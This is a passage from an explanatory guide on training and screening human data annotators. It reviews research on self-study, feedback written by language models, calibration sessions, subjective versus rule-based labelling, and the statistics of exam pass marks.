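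The feedback also corrected false confidence. Participants without it were wrong more than half the time when they felt most certain, whereas those with it did very well when they felt certain. This may be partly because people take readable text for human text. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were about eight times higher when participants found the human text easier to read. With feedback, they were about three times higher, which suggests that participants had learned to rely less on readability.

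Practice without feedback is less promising. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that participants overall could not tell machine-written news from human-written news. It reports an improvement over the first 15 to 20 judgments and a decline after about 30, but the 1,054 participants made only 2,318 judgments, or about two each. The few who reached a fifteenth judgment may have been unusually keen, so the improvement could be a selection effect.

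Long experience with language models may be worth more than any short training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to judge whether articles were written by a person or a model, and gave them no feedback. Five who often used language models for writing identified 92.7% of GPT-4o's articles and rarely flagged a human one. Four who did not use them that way caught 56.7% but also flagged about half of the human articles, so they were practically guessing. The majority vote of the five was wrong on only one of 300 articles across several models. The researchers noticed one excellent annotator, then recruited four more with a similar background. All four did well, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but people who edit text for a living may also be better readers in general.

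### Reading examples, practising and checking others' work

Clark and colleagues' best training combined examples with practice, so their experiment can't show which of the two helped. Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tested them separately in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*. Their task was web search rather than annotation: crowd workers answered questions that took several searches and wrote down their steps. The researchers assigned workers in rotation to five groups. Four groups did two training tasks, and then all workers were given the same five test questions.

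| Training | Accuracy per test question | Workers who finished at least one test question | Average training pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 53% | $0 |
| Solve two extra questions | 0.54 | 25% | $2.43 |
| Solve two, then see an expert's solution to each | 0.51 | 26% | $2.44 |
| Read two expert solutions | 0.61 | 52% | $0.20 |
| Check two other workers' solutions | 0.55 | 44% | $1.00 |

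Reading expert solutions gave the highest accuracy for the lowest pay. Reading expert solutions and checking other workers' solutions both had a statistically significant advantage over no training, but they did not differ significantly from each other. When the researchers averaged accuracy by worker instead of by question, only the gain from expert solutions remained significant.

Dropout makes some of these comparisons unreliable. In the two groups that had to solve extra questions, only about a quarter of the workers finished at least one test question. Those workers were probably the more persistent ones, which would inflate their groups' results. The comparison between expert solutions and no training is more reliable because those two groups lost workers at about the same rate.

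Solving a question and then seeing the expert's solution helped surprisingly little, given that most practice items work this way. Doroudi and colleagues found that it did reduce one common mistake, submitting the answer to an intermediate step as the final answer. On one question, this mistake made up 31% of errors among workers trained this way and 61% among untrained workers, and accuracy was 84% and 67% respectively. On the one question without this trap, however, the trained workers scored 26%, compared with 43% for the untrained workers. The researchers suspect that workers looked at the solution only to see where they had gone wrong and did not study how the expert searched.

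This is a good reason to build practice items around known errors, but not to rely on them alone. Labelling usually involves fewer strategies than web search, so correcting a few mistakes may be enough. For tasks with several steps, candidates should probably read complete worked examples first. Doroudi and colleagues also suggest asking people how the expert's approach compared with their own, which would make the solution harder to skip.

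In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether checking other workers' solutions could replace reading expert ones. Workers who checked a short solution and then a long one scored 0.59, the same as a new group that read expert solutions. Workers who checked randomly chosen solutions scored 0.57. A subset of 34 workers who happened to get a medium-length solution followed by a very long one scored 0.69. The researchers picked out this subset afterwards, and workers who finish checking a very long solution may be unusually diligent, so the result needs a new test.

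### Feedback written by a language model

A language model can respond to whatever reason the candidate gives, whereas fixed feedback covers only the mistakes its writer expected. The best experimental evidence on such feedback comes from counselling. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) had 94 novices practise with simulated patients and randomly gave some of them feedback from a model trained on expert-annotated examples. The novices with feedback got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said, by about a third of a standard deviation. Those who only practised did not improve at either and became less empathetic. Language models also scored the conversations, so some of the gain may reflect a preference that the scoring models shared with the feedback model.

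The content of model feedback needs checking. In *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025), eight models commented on short stories, most of which the researchers had deliberately damaged. Human raters gave GPT-4's suggestions 0.83 out of 1 for whether they would improve the story, but only 0.59 for whether they would repair the damage. The models also praised stories that had obvious problems. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. Giving feedback on practice items is also easier, because the project already has the gold label and the reason for it, and the model only has to compare them with the candidate's explanation.

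Annotators who learn the guidelines from a model may also pick up its opinions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which people who saw a model's suggested labels moved towards them. The model then scored much higher against the resulting labels. The suggestions came during real labelling, but a model that explains the rules could pass on its misreadings in the same way. If annotators share the model's errors, their labels will inflate its score, so a project should not use the model under evaluation, or a close relative, as the tutor.

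### Where self-study falls short

Candidates can finish the material without understanding it. Annotators confused Kasner and colleagues' error categories even after seeing a detailed tutorial with examples of individual errors. Practice items catch some misunderstandings, but only if candidates read the feedback.

Examples can also narrow what annotators look for, a risk that Clark and colleagues raise about pointing out particular features. One of Russell and colleagues' successful annotators relied heavily on words that AI models overuse, and did worse on articles by Claude, whose overused words were unfamiliar. Another was misled by informal writing, and caught 93% of paraphrased GPT-4o articles but 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) traces biases in crowdsourced benchmarks to the instructions that the datasets' creators wrote. It should help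 to vary the examples and include some where the obvious cue points to the wrong label.

Self-study also handles lucky answers badly. A candidate who picks the right label for the wrong reason sees the word "correct" and moves on.

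## Live instruction and correction

An instructor can catch a lucky answer by asking the candidate to explain it. For example, a candidate might correctly label a claim "supported" but give the reason "everyone knows this". The instructor can then correct the misunderstanding of the label within a minute, and the candidate can ask about similar cases.

Live teaching takes far more of an instructor's time than a recorded walkthrough, and researchers have rarely tested what it adds. Most of the evidence comes from projects that measured agreement between annotators before and after a meeting but also changed other things.

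### Three ways to give feedback

In live correction, an instructor and an annotator discuss a label the annotator has just chosen. This works well when one person has misunderstood something and the instructor knows the right answer. A calibration session, where several annotators compare their labels, can also expose an unclear rule, because two people may have followed it carefully and still chosen different labels. Written feedback, which arrives after the annotator has finished a batch, is easier to give to many people, but the instructor has to guess why the annotator chose a label unless the annotator wrote down a reason. A presentation followed by questions is live instruction but not live correction, because nobody examines the annotators' own labels.

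In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) used written feedback rather than conversation to train seven people who answered multiple-choice questions and explained their choices. The trainees spent 20 minutes on each of four tasks, which included spotting logical fallacies and grading essays by learners of English. Two researchers marked the answers and returned them for the trainees to review. Trainees could give feedback too, by flagging unclear questions. They repeatedly flagged questions that referred to a video, so the researchers removed such questions from the main task.

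The researchers considered the training effective because the first real batch needed few corrections, but that is weak evidence of accuracy. In the main work, the annotators chose the right answer 69% of the time on fallacies and 55% of the time on essay grades, where random guessing among the three grades would be right 33% of the time.

### A session step by step

A session should make annotators commit to a label before they hear anyone else's. The following invented example returns to the pilot batch's claim that a law took effect in March, when the source says only that parliament passed it in April. The guidelines don't cover conflicts like this, which annotators have to infer.

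1. Four annotators label the claim alone, and each writes a one-line reason.
2. The instructor reveals all the labels at once. Two annotators chose "contradicted" and two chose "not in source".
3. The instructor asks for reasons. One annotator points out that laws don't normally take effect before parliament passes them. Another replies that the source never gives the date on which the law took effect.
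4. The instructor reads out the written rule and asks which label it supports. The annotators find that it doesn't settle the question.
5. The project lead decides that a conflict counts if an ordinary reader would infer it from the source, and adds this decision to the guidelines with the law as an example.
6. The annotators label two new claims alone. The source says that a museum first opened in 2015. One claim gives the museum's visitor numbers for 2012 and is "contradicted", while the other gives them for 2016 and is "not in source".

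Annotators should write down their labels and reasons before discussing them, because an instructor can't recover independent opinions once people have heard each other. Annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* moved towards a model's suggested labels, and people may well defer to a confident colleague in the same way. Written reasons also make it harder for annotators to change their explanations to fit the majority. The instructor should probably speak last so that annotators don't defer to the instructor either.

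Reading the rule aloud helps the instructor tell a misreading from a gap in the guidelines. If the rule had clearly covered inferred conflicts, the instructor would only have needed to correct the two annotators who missed it. The written decision is for people who join later or miss the meeting. The new claims are a better test than asking whether everyone now agrees about the law, since the annotators have just heard that answer. Using two claims also catches anyone who has learned to call every unmentioned date "contradicted".

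Sessions usually focus on items the annotators disagreed on. Including a few items they all agreed on is also useful, because annotators who share a misreading won't disagree about it.

### The empathy-annotation programme

In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) describe an unusually thorough programme for crowd annotators. They hired freelancers on Upwork to label replies to people who had posted about their mental health. For each reply, annotators judged whether three forms of empathy were absent, weak or strong: emotional reactions, interpretations of the other person's feelings, and attempts to explore those feelings.

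Some of the rules were hard to guess. "Everything will be fine" counts as a weak emotional reaction because it doesn't name a feeling, whereas "I feel really sad for you" counts as a strong one. A reply that only gives advice counts as having no empathy, however kind it sounds. Annotators also had to highlight the words that justified their label, which gives an instructor some idea of why they chose it.

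The training combined self-study, live instruction and feedback on finished work:

- Annotators read the instructions and worked through ten examples in an automated system, which gave prewritten feedback on both right and wrong answers.
- They then had a call of up to an hour with the researchers about the instructions and the annotation tool. They asked questions about the guidelines, and the researchers report that this greatly helped to clear up ambiguities.
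- Each annotator labelled 20 randomly chosen posts, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. They stopped working with two people and gave the others further feedback.
- During the main work, the researchers checked at least 20 more posts from each annotator on at least two occasions. Annotators could ask questions by chat throughout.

The call counts as live instruction because the account mentions questions about the rules but no discussion of an annotator's own labels. The feedback on the 20 posts and the later feedback each came after a batch. Holding the call after the ten examples was probably a good choice, since annotators had already seen some difficult cases and knew what to ask.

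The eight trained annotators reached an average pairwise kappa of 0.69. Sharma and colleagues compare this with about 0.60 in earlier work on empathy in face-to-face therapy, but the material and the labels were different. They did not measure agreement before training, so nobody can tell how much the programme raised it. The researchers also dismissed two people, which may have raised the final figure. Each person had a different set of 20 posts, so an annotator with an easy set had a better chance of staying.

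### Agreement before and after calibration sessions

Two recent projects did measure agreement over time. Their annotators were graduate students and researchers rather than crowd annotators.

For *The GDN-CC Dataset*, Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) hired five graduate students in political science to label contributions to a 2019 French national consultation. The students divided each contribution into separate ideas and marked the parts of each idea as statements, solutions or premises. They first attended a live presentation and completed three examples with known answers. After a third of the work, four of them met for a calibration session, where they discussed difficulties and some texts that two people had labelled very differently. The fifth could not attend and received a written report, which was closer to written feedback than to calibration.

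The researchers measured agreement on boundaries with WindowDiff. This measure slides a window of 15 tokens (words or parts of words) along the text and records how often two annotators placed different numbers of boundaries inside it. A lower value means better agreement.

| Measure | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| WindowDiff, mean (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| WindowDiff, median (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.06 |
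| Overlap between the ideas marked (micro-F1) | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Agreement on the type of each part, mean | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Agreement on the type of each part, median | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Lequeu and colleagues credit the meeting with much of the improvement. They may be right, but each student had labelled about 100 texts by then and would probably have improved with practice anyway. The study had no comparison group that continued without a meeting, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from practice.

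The last two rows also suggest that the improvement was uneven. Agreement on the type of each part rose a lot for a typical text but hardly at all on average, so it must have stayed low or fallen on some texts. Students often confused statements with premises, especially when a citizen used personal experience as an argument. One contributor complained that speed limits change too often and listed the limits along three kilometres of road near home. The list could be an observation or a reason for the complaint. A clearer rule for such cases might help more than another discussion.

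In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2025) held a calibration session after each of four training rounds. Two annotators labelled messages from emotional-support conversations by how the writer was coping with distress. One of the nine labels was "disavowal", which applies, for instance, when someone blames a missed promotion entirely on a biased boss. Each round covered ten new dialogues, and the four rounds totalled 461 messages.

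| Round | Cohen's kappa | Messages for which both annotators found the AI suggestion helpful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.496 | 58.1% |
| 2 | 0.426 | 54.1% |
| 3 | 0.642 | 60.2% |
| 4 | 0.667 | 67.3% |

The dip in the second round came after the researchers introduced a simplified procedure for judging messages. The annotators may have needed time to adjust, but the dip could also be due to chance. With about 115 messages in a round and labels as unevenly distributed as in the final dataset, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly ±0.12. The rise from 0.426 to 0.642 is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

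The cause of the rise is much harder to identify. The annotators updated the written rules after every round, the dialogues changed each time, and the researchers were also improving an AI tool that suggested labels. If both annotators saw the same suggestion and accepted it, they would agree whether or not they had learned anything. The share of suggestions that both found helpful fell and rose with kappa, which is consistent with the tool having raised agreement. But annotators may also have approved of the same suggestions more often because they understood the labels better.

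The gain lasted through the main annotation work, where kappa was 0.639 across 2,336 messages, again with suggestions from the tool. Both annotators had co-written the study and had expertise in psychology, so crowd annotators might need longer to reach this level of agreement.

Part of the benefit may come from the rules that such meetings produce. Under Na and colleagues' final handbook, simple thanks do not count as a defence, and neither does factual criticism of another person unless the writer is protecting their self-esteem or shifting blame. A new annotator could learn these rules by reading them. A project could test how much the discussion itself matters by giving the finished handbook to two new groups and holding meetings with only one of them.

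### Controlled comparisons

Three experiments from 2012 and 2021 compared groups that received different feedback. Participants in all three wrote text rather than labelling it, so the results may not carry over to annotation.

Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, asked crowd workers to review six products they owned. One group received no immediate feedback. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data*, later summarized the study as finding that the reviews improved both when workers assessed their own writing and when someone else assessed it. The feedback came through software called Shepherd, so it was more like written feedback than a live discussion. Since self-assessment also helped, some of the benefit of feedback may come from taking a second look.

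Nangia and colleagues tested whether it matters who gives the feedback. They randomly assigned crowd workers to four groups, all of which wrote multiple-choice questions about short passages. A baseline group only wrote questions. A second group also explained each question in one to three sentences. The other two groups took a tutorial and then went through three practice rounds. After each round, workers received written feedback and some were eliminated. Experts assessed all the work in one group. In the other, experts assessed the first round and the best crowd workers assessed the rest.

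The aim was to write questions that people could answer and language models could not. The researchers measured how far two models of the time fell behind people on questions where all the human answers agreed:

| Group | Gap for RoBERTa (percentage points) | Gap for UnifiedQA (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Written explanations | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Crowd feedback | 9.7 | 1.4 |
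| Expert feedback | 13.9 | 6.7 |

The gaps were largest under expert feedback, and those under crowd feedback were inconsistent. Experts also agreed with each other much more when grading questions, with an alpha of 0.65 against 0.33 for the crowd. In the crowd-feedback group, the questions became harder mainly after the first round, the only one that experts had assessed.

However, the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of selection. The experts' grades determined both what feedback people got and who stayed, and only 20% of the people who finished the tutorial reached the final round. The better questions could have come from teaching people, selecting the right people, or both. Writing harder questions is also a different goal from labeling correctly. Agreement on the answers was lower with expert feedback (an alpha of 0.67) than in the baseline group (0.81),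 probably because the questions were harder for people too. Both models are now very old, so the gaps are useful only for comparing the groups.

Asking for written explanations achieved little because many people did not write real ones. In a sample of 100 explanations, about 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates, and nearly all of these were trivial, such as a remark that the question needs deep knowledge. An instructor who asked for the reason in conversation would notice this immediately.

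Explanations can be more useful when annotators have to respond to them. Nangia and colleagues cite *MicroTalk* by Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in which crowd annotators justified a label, read someone else's justification and then reconsidered. This significantly improved the accuracy of their labels. The written exchange resembles the part of a calibration session in which annotators hear each other's reasons.

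The most direct test of live contact with experts found no benefit. Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, gave crowd workers a short text and asked for three statements: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. Other workers in the same group checked a sample of the statements. The experiment ran for five week-long rounds with three groups:

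- The baseline group, with 37 people, had no direct help from experts.
- A second group of 30 got new rules from linguists after each round. The linguists banned words that gave away the answer and offered bonuses for optional challenges, such as using background knowledge.
- A third group of 32 got similar rules and could also talk to the linguists on Slack, a chat platform. The linguists answered questions, gave individual feedback and posted good examples.

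The linguists' rules made the test harder for models, but the chat had no measurable effect on the dataset. Agreement (kappa) was 0.71 in the baseline group, 0.64 with the new rules and 0.63 with the rules and chat. It probably fell because the statements were harder rather than because the checking was more careless. The chat took the linguists another eight to ten hours a week.

The group with chat attempted the optional challenges less often (in 21.2% of statements, versus 28.6%) but followed them more accurately in the last two rounds. Parrish and colleagues suggest that these workers chose more carefully where to apply them.

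The result is evidence against open chat as a cheap way to improve data, but it is weaker evidence about live correction. The second group received individual feedback by email when its members did badly on the challenges, so the experiment compared chat with email rather than with no feedback. Workers could ignore the chat, and the number who were active fell from 23 in the first round to 16 in the fourth. Most of their questions were about whether an approach would meet a challenge. A compulsory session on each person's own mistakes might have had more effect, particularly in a labelling task, but this experiment provides no evidence that it would.

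Parrish and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tang, Yin and Ho (2019) in which crowd workers labelled images and transcribed audio better when they could communicate directly with each other. Talking to other annotators may help more than talking to experts, or discussion may help more with labelling than with writing. These experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

### When discussion teaches a mistake

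The main objection to calibration sessions is that everyone can end up agreeing on the wrong answer if the instructor misstates a rule or a confident annotator persuades the rest.

Suppose that two annotators check 20 claims against a source that supports ten of them. Before the session, each annotator wrongly accepts three unsupported claims, and no claim is wrongly accepted by both. Five of the claims drop a word like "may". For example, the source says that a drug "may reduce pain", but the model's answer says that it "reduces pain". The guidelines count these five claims as unsupported, but the instructor mistakenly tells both annotators that the wording is close enough. Afterwards, both annotators accept all five and make no other mistakes.

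| Illustrative data | Before the session | After the session |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels from each annotator | 17 of 20 (85%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Claims on which they agree | 14 of 20 (70%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.34 | 1 |
| Claims that both get wrong | 0 | 5 |

Before the session, every mistake caused a disagreement, so a third person could have found all six mistakes by checking the claims the annotators disagreed on. This check was no longer possible after the session because the annotators agreed on every claim.

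A project can guard against this by comparing the annotators' labels with gold labels from someone who did not lead the session, since the instructor's gold labels would probably contain the same mistake. The annotators should label the gold-labeled items alone before and after the session, without discussing them in between. In the example, their accuracy would fall while their agreement rose, and the five new errors would all be the same kind.

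None of the projects that held calibration sessions reports such a check. Lequeu and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators, as did Na and colleagues, whose two annotators also settled the final labels by consensus. The published figures show only that the labels became more consistent, though the sessions may well have made them more correct too.

### Teaching one answer or keeping different views

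Discussion can also remove disagreement that was worth keeping. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two aims. In prescriptive annotation, all annotators apply the one view set out in the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views, and the project records the differences. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

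When annotators disagree in a prescriptive project, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and a calibration session is a sensible way to find out which. In a descriptive project, they may have made mistakes or simply hold different beliefs, and agreement figures can't distinguish between the two.

Röttger and colleagues illustrated the contrast by having 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly divided the people into three groups of 20:

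| Group | What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

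A short definition did not increase agreement among annotators, and the control group disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group. Annotators given a vague rule apparently fall back on their own opinions. The resulting labels are hard to use because they neither follow a single standard nor come from a proper survey of people's views.

The experiment is also good evidence for written guidelines, since the researchers assigned people at random and the account mentions no live session. Detailed rules alone raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 on a question many people would call highly subjective. A project with vague guidelines should probably rewrite them before spending time on meetings. The figures show that people applied the rules in the same way, but not whether the prescriptive labels were correct.

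Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, studied disagreement about language models' replies. They recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course and gave them an hour of live, interactive training, with examples of helpfulness, harmlessness and false statements by models. The researchers kept the instructions general and left "quality" undefined because they wanted personal interpretations. The annotators worked on 720 conversations, each with two possible replies. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose the better reply and noted how much better it was. Two people labelled every item.

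Agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa (which counts larger differences more heavily) of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences. The annotators strongly disagreed on about 10% of the ratings and 13% of the preferences, but the two sets of items overlapped little (0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). Even for the same person, the preference implied by their two ratings matched the one they stated directly only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format rather than a complete reversal.

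Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that disagreement depends largely on how the question is asked and who answers it. But each item had only two annotators, so one careless rating could make it look ambiguous. Careless ratings could therefore keep the overlap between formats low even if some replies really were harder to judge. The experiment gave no group a precise definition of quality, so it can't show how much training could reduce the disagreement.

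Deleting every disputed item would remove many that might cause no dispute under a different question. An instructor who settles each dispute in a meeting can also bias the labels. If the instructor prefers short replies, the group may learn to prefer them too, and the labels from all 33 people will then reflect the instructor's taste.

Whether to teach annotators one correct label should depend on what the final score is meant to measure. Teaching one label makes sense if the score measures facts or compliance with a written rule, such as whether a source supports a claim, a calculation is right, or a reply breaks a content policy. If the score measures how people react, such as whether a joke offends them or which of two accurate replies they prefer, the project should keep their different answers.

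Keeping different answers is useful only if the annotators resemble the people whose views matter. Two computer science students can't represent the public, even if they answer honestly. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing the range of views on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. They cite a study of toxic language that collected labels from 641 people but could cover only 15 texts.

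Many projects need both approaches. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues taught their annotators the right answers but left sample explanations out of the guide and mostly withheld feedback on the explanations people wrote. They wanted to study how people explain things, and examples could have made everyone write the same way. A project that compares model replies could likewise fix the answer to "Is this reply accurate?" and leave "Which reply do you prefer?" open.

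Annotators can make mistakes even when they are giving an opinion. One may reverse the scale, or prefer a reply because of a date that is wrong. The instructor can explain the scale or point out the error in the date, then let the annotator choose again without recommending a label. If annotators still disagree, for example because one prefers a shorter reply and another a more detailed one, the project should store each annotator's label instead of only the majority's choice.

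## The graded exam and its pass mark

An exam tests what annotators can do without explanations or hints. Candidates label items that have gold labels, and the project accepts anyone who reaches the pass mark. This works only for questions with a correct answer, so a project that wants people's own opinions can test only whether candidates understand the task.

### Building the exam

At least two experts should label each possible exam item without seeing each other's answers. If there are two possible labels and each of two experts independently gets 5% of items wrong, both will be wrong on 0.25% of items. Once the project sets aside every item they disagree on, about 0.3% of the remaining gold labels will be wrong. This check would miss a misreading that both experts share, which is a reason to choose at least one expert who did not write the guidelines.

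Luo, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *RiskCueBench*, prepared an exam for a video task in roughly this way. Their annotators watch videos of events such as car crashes and protests, decide whether each one shows a risk, and mark when the first warning signs appear. Three researchers independently labelled 60 videos and then discussed their disagreements. In one video, a car drifted slowly towards the next lane, and they disagreed about whether the warning began with the first small deviation or only when the car came close to the one beside it. They settled on the earliest moment when a reasonable observer would see that an incident had become more likely. After several such refinements, they reached 96% consensus.

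A disputed item is worth keeping if the guidelines now settle it, because it tests whether candidates know the rule. If no rule settles it, the project should drop it. But dropping hard items makes the exam easier than the job. In Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues' *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), crowd annotators marked every meaning they could see in computer-generated pictures of ambiguous words. A picture for "crane" might show the bird, the machine or both. The exam used only pictures with unambiguous answers. In the main work, annotators could not reach the required agreement on 9,496 of 104,450 pictures, even with up to nine people per picture. A candidate's score on such an exam probably overstates how well they will do in the main work.

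The exam also needs more items with rare labels than a random sample would contain. Annotators found two or more meanings in only about 5% of Kaskov and colleagues' pictures. Their exam had 21 items and a pass mark of 18, and the account of it does not give the mix of labels. If the researchers had drawn the items at random, a candidate who never noticed a second meaning but made no other mistakes would have had a 98% chance of passing.

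The same problem affects known traps, such as taking "supported" to mean "true", as annotators in the invented pilot did. If only two of 20 items test that mistake, a candidate can get both wrong and still score 18. Including three items per trap and requiring candidates to get at least two of them right, separately from the overall pass mark, would solve this. Someone who has misread the rule will miss all three. A candidate who randomly mislabels 5% of items will miss two or more of the three only 0.7% of the time, so the extra requirement rejects few good candidates, even with five traps.

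Practice items and examples from the guidelines don't belong in the exam, because candidates can remember the answer without understanding it. Retakes need fresh items for the same reason, so a project that allows three attempts at a 20-item exam needs at least 60 items. Luo and colleagues drew their 50-video exam from the 60 videos the researchers had labelled, so a second exam of the same length would have had to reuse at least 40 videos from the first.

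### How the mix of labels affects workers

Candidates notice when one answer keeps coming up, and some act on it. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) measured how much this matters. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether products matched a search on an online shop. An iPhone case, for example, does not match a search for "iphone". The other two labels, "off topic" and "spam", were rare in the test data. Workers had to get through 20 training questions, with feedback on their mistakes, before they could start. They then got five more training questions for every 20 ordinary ones.

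The researchers randomly divided 255 workers into five groups that differed only in the mix of correct answers in the training questions. In the test data, 82.7% of results were "not matching".

| Training questions with the answer "not matching" | Accuracy of individual workers | "Not matching" results that workers labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
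| 47% | 74.9% | 77.4% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% |

Workers correctly identified more of the non-matching results in the test when "not matching" had been the right answer more often in training. Accuracy was highest in the group whose training resembled the test, but even that group's average was below the 82.7% a worker would have scored by answering "not matching" every time.

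Majority votes, by contrast, were most accurate (87.7%) in the group whose training questions were split almost evenly between "matching" and "not matching". They were 85% accurate in the group whose training questions were 84% "not matching". Le and colleagues conclude that training questions should be balanced so that workers don't learn to expect one label. Their explanation is plausible, but the two groups differ by less than three points, and only 25 people in the first and 17 in the second had passed the training. The paper gives no significance test.

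A lopsided exam also lets candidates score well by always giving the most common answer. If 90% of possible items have the same answer and a project draws 20 at random, a candidate who always gives that answer has a 68% chance of scoring 18 or more. Balancing the labels prevents this. The project should then tell the people it accepts that the real work has a different mix. Le and colleagues varied training questions rather than a separate exam, but their results suggest that annotators who aren't told this may look for rare labels too eagerly.

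### Rule quizzes, sample labelling and open answers

A rule quiz tests knowledge of the guidelines, usually with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions. It is easy to write, and a program can grade it. It helps find people who haven't read the guidelines, but someone can correctly answer that "supported" means "the source backs the claim" and then label the next claim from general knowledge rather than the source.

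In sample labelling, candidates do the actual task on items with gold labels, so the exam tests whether they can apply the rules. This format should carry the most weight when the job consists of choosing labels. It can't show whether a candidate chose the right label for a bad reason, and a candidate who guesses between two options will get about half the answers right.

Open answers, in which a candidate might explain a label, correct a model's reply or describe a flaw in it, can expose bad reasons. They are much harder to grade, because two good answers may share hardly any words. The crowdsourcing company Toloka describes three grading methods in *Screen annotators with Exams for higher-quality data*. A program can check for an exact match with a reference answer, which suits fixed labels. A language model can judge whether an answer is close enough to a reference, for example when a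 candidate draws a box around an object. For open answers with no single reference, the platform can apply the quality criteria already used for the project's real work. One exam can combine these methods.

Toloka's product announcement gives no evidence about how well the grading works. A project that uses a model to grade should have two people grade some of the same answers, including a few that are fluent but wrong. Toloka also offers an AI agent that writes the exam. That could save time, but the project's experts still need to label the items themselves, because otherwise the agent's mistakes would become gold labels.

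A sensible order is a short quiz on the rules, then sample labelling, then written reasons for three or four of the labels. The quiz keeps people who skipped the guidelines from using up exam items. The written reasons take time to grade, so it makes sense to read them only for candidates who have passed the first two parts.

### Chance and the pass mark

A score on a short exam depends a good deal on luck. Let *p* be the share of items a candidate would label correctly in the long run, and suppose that each item is an independent trial. The probability of getting exactly *k* items right out of *n* is

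C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding this up for every passing score gives the probability of passing. On a 20-item exam with a pass mark of 18, a candidate who is right 80% of the time scores 18 with probability 0.137, 19 with probability 0.058 and 20 with probability 0.012. The total is 0.21. For a candidate who is right 95% of the time, it is 0.92.

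Retakes undo much of the screening. If the 80% candidate takes three exams with fresh items and learns nothing between them, the chance of failing all three is 0.794³, or 0.50, so the candidate gets in about half the time.

| Candidate's true accuracy | 18 of 20, one attempt | 18 of 20, up to three attempts | 90 of 100, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| 85% | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
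| 90% | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 95% | 0.92 | over 0.99 | 0.99 |

The pass mark is 90% in every column, but the 100-item exam separates the 80% candidate from the 95% candidate almost perfectly. A candidate whose true accuracy is right at the pass mark will pass or fail largely by luck, however long the exam is. A single score is also uncertain, especially on a short exam. A score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 68% to 99%, while 90 out of 100 narrows the range to between 82% and 95% (95% confidence intervals).

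If a project can't afford a longer exam, it can raise the pass mark, but it will then turn away more good candidates:

| Pass mark on 20 items | 80% candidates admitted | 95% candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 41% | 2% |
| 18 | 21% | 8% |
| 19 | 7% | 26% |
| 20 | 1% | 64% |

The best pass mark depends on who applies. Suppose that 100 people take the exam, of whom 20 are right 95% of the time and 80 are right 80% of the time. With a pass mark of 18 out of 20, the project accepts about 18 good annotators and 16 weak ones, so nearly half of its new team is weak. If everyone gets three attempts at that mark, it accepts all 20 good annotators and about 40 weak ones. A pass mark of 19 with a single attempt lets in about 15 good annotators and 6 weak ones. A strict exam helps more when good candidates are scarce, provided that enough people apply to replace the good ones it rejects. A project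 that collects several labels per item can be more lenient, as long as the weak annotators' mistakes are random.

A project can also save time by splitting a 100-item exam, giving everyone the first 20 items and the other 80 only to those who score at least 15. Someone who is right 95% of the time scores below 15 about 3 times in 10,000, whereas someone guessing between two labels does so 98% of the time.

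These calculations apply to slips rather than misread rules, and they assume that candidates learn nothing between attempts. Retakes are easier to justify when something has changed since the last attempt. The MENLO project retrained people who fell short on the practice tests before letting them continue.

### Pass marks in four recent projects

Four projects from 2025 and 2026 describe their exams in enough detail to compare. The last two columns of the table below use the earlier formula to estimate how often annotators with a known accuracy would pass.

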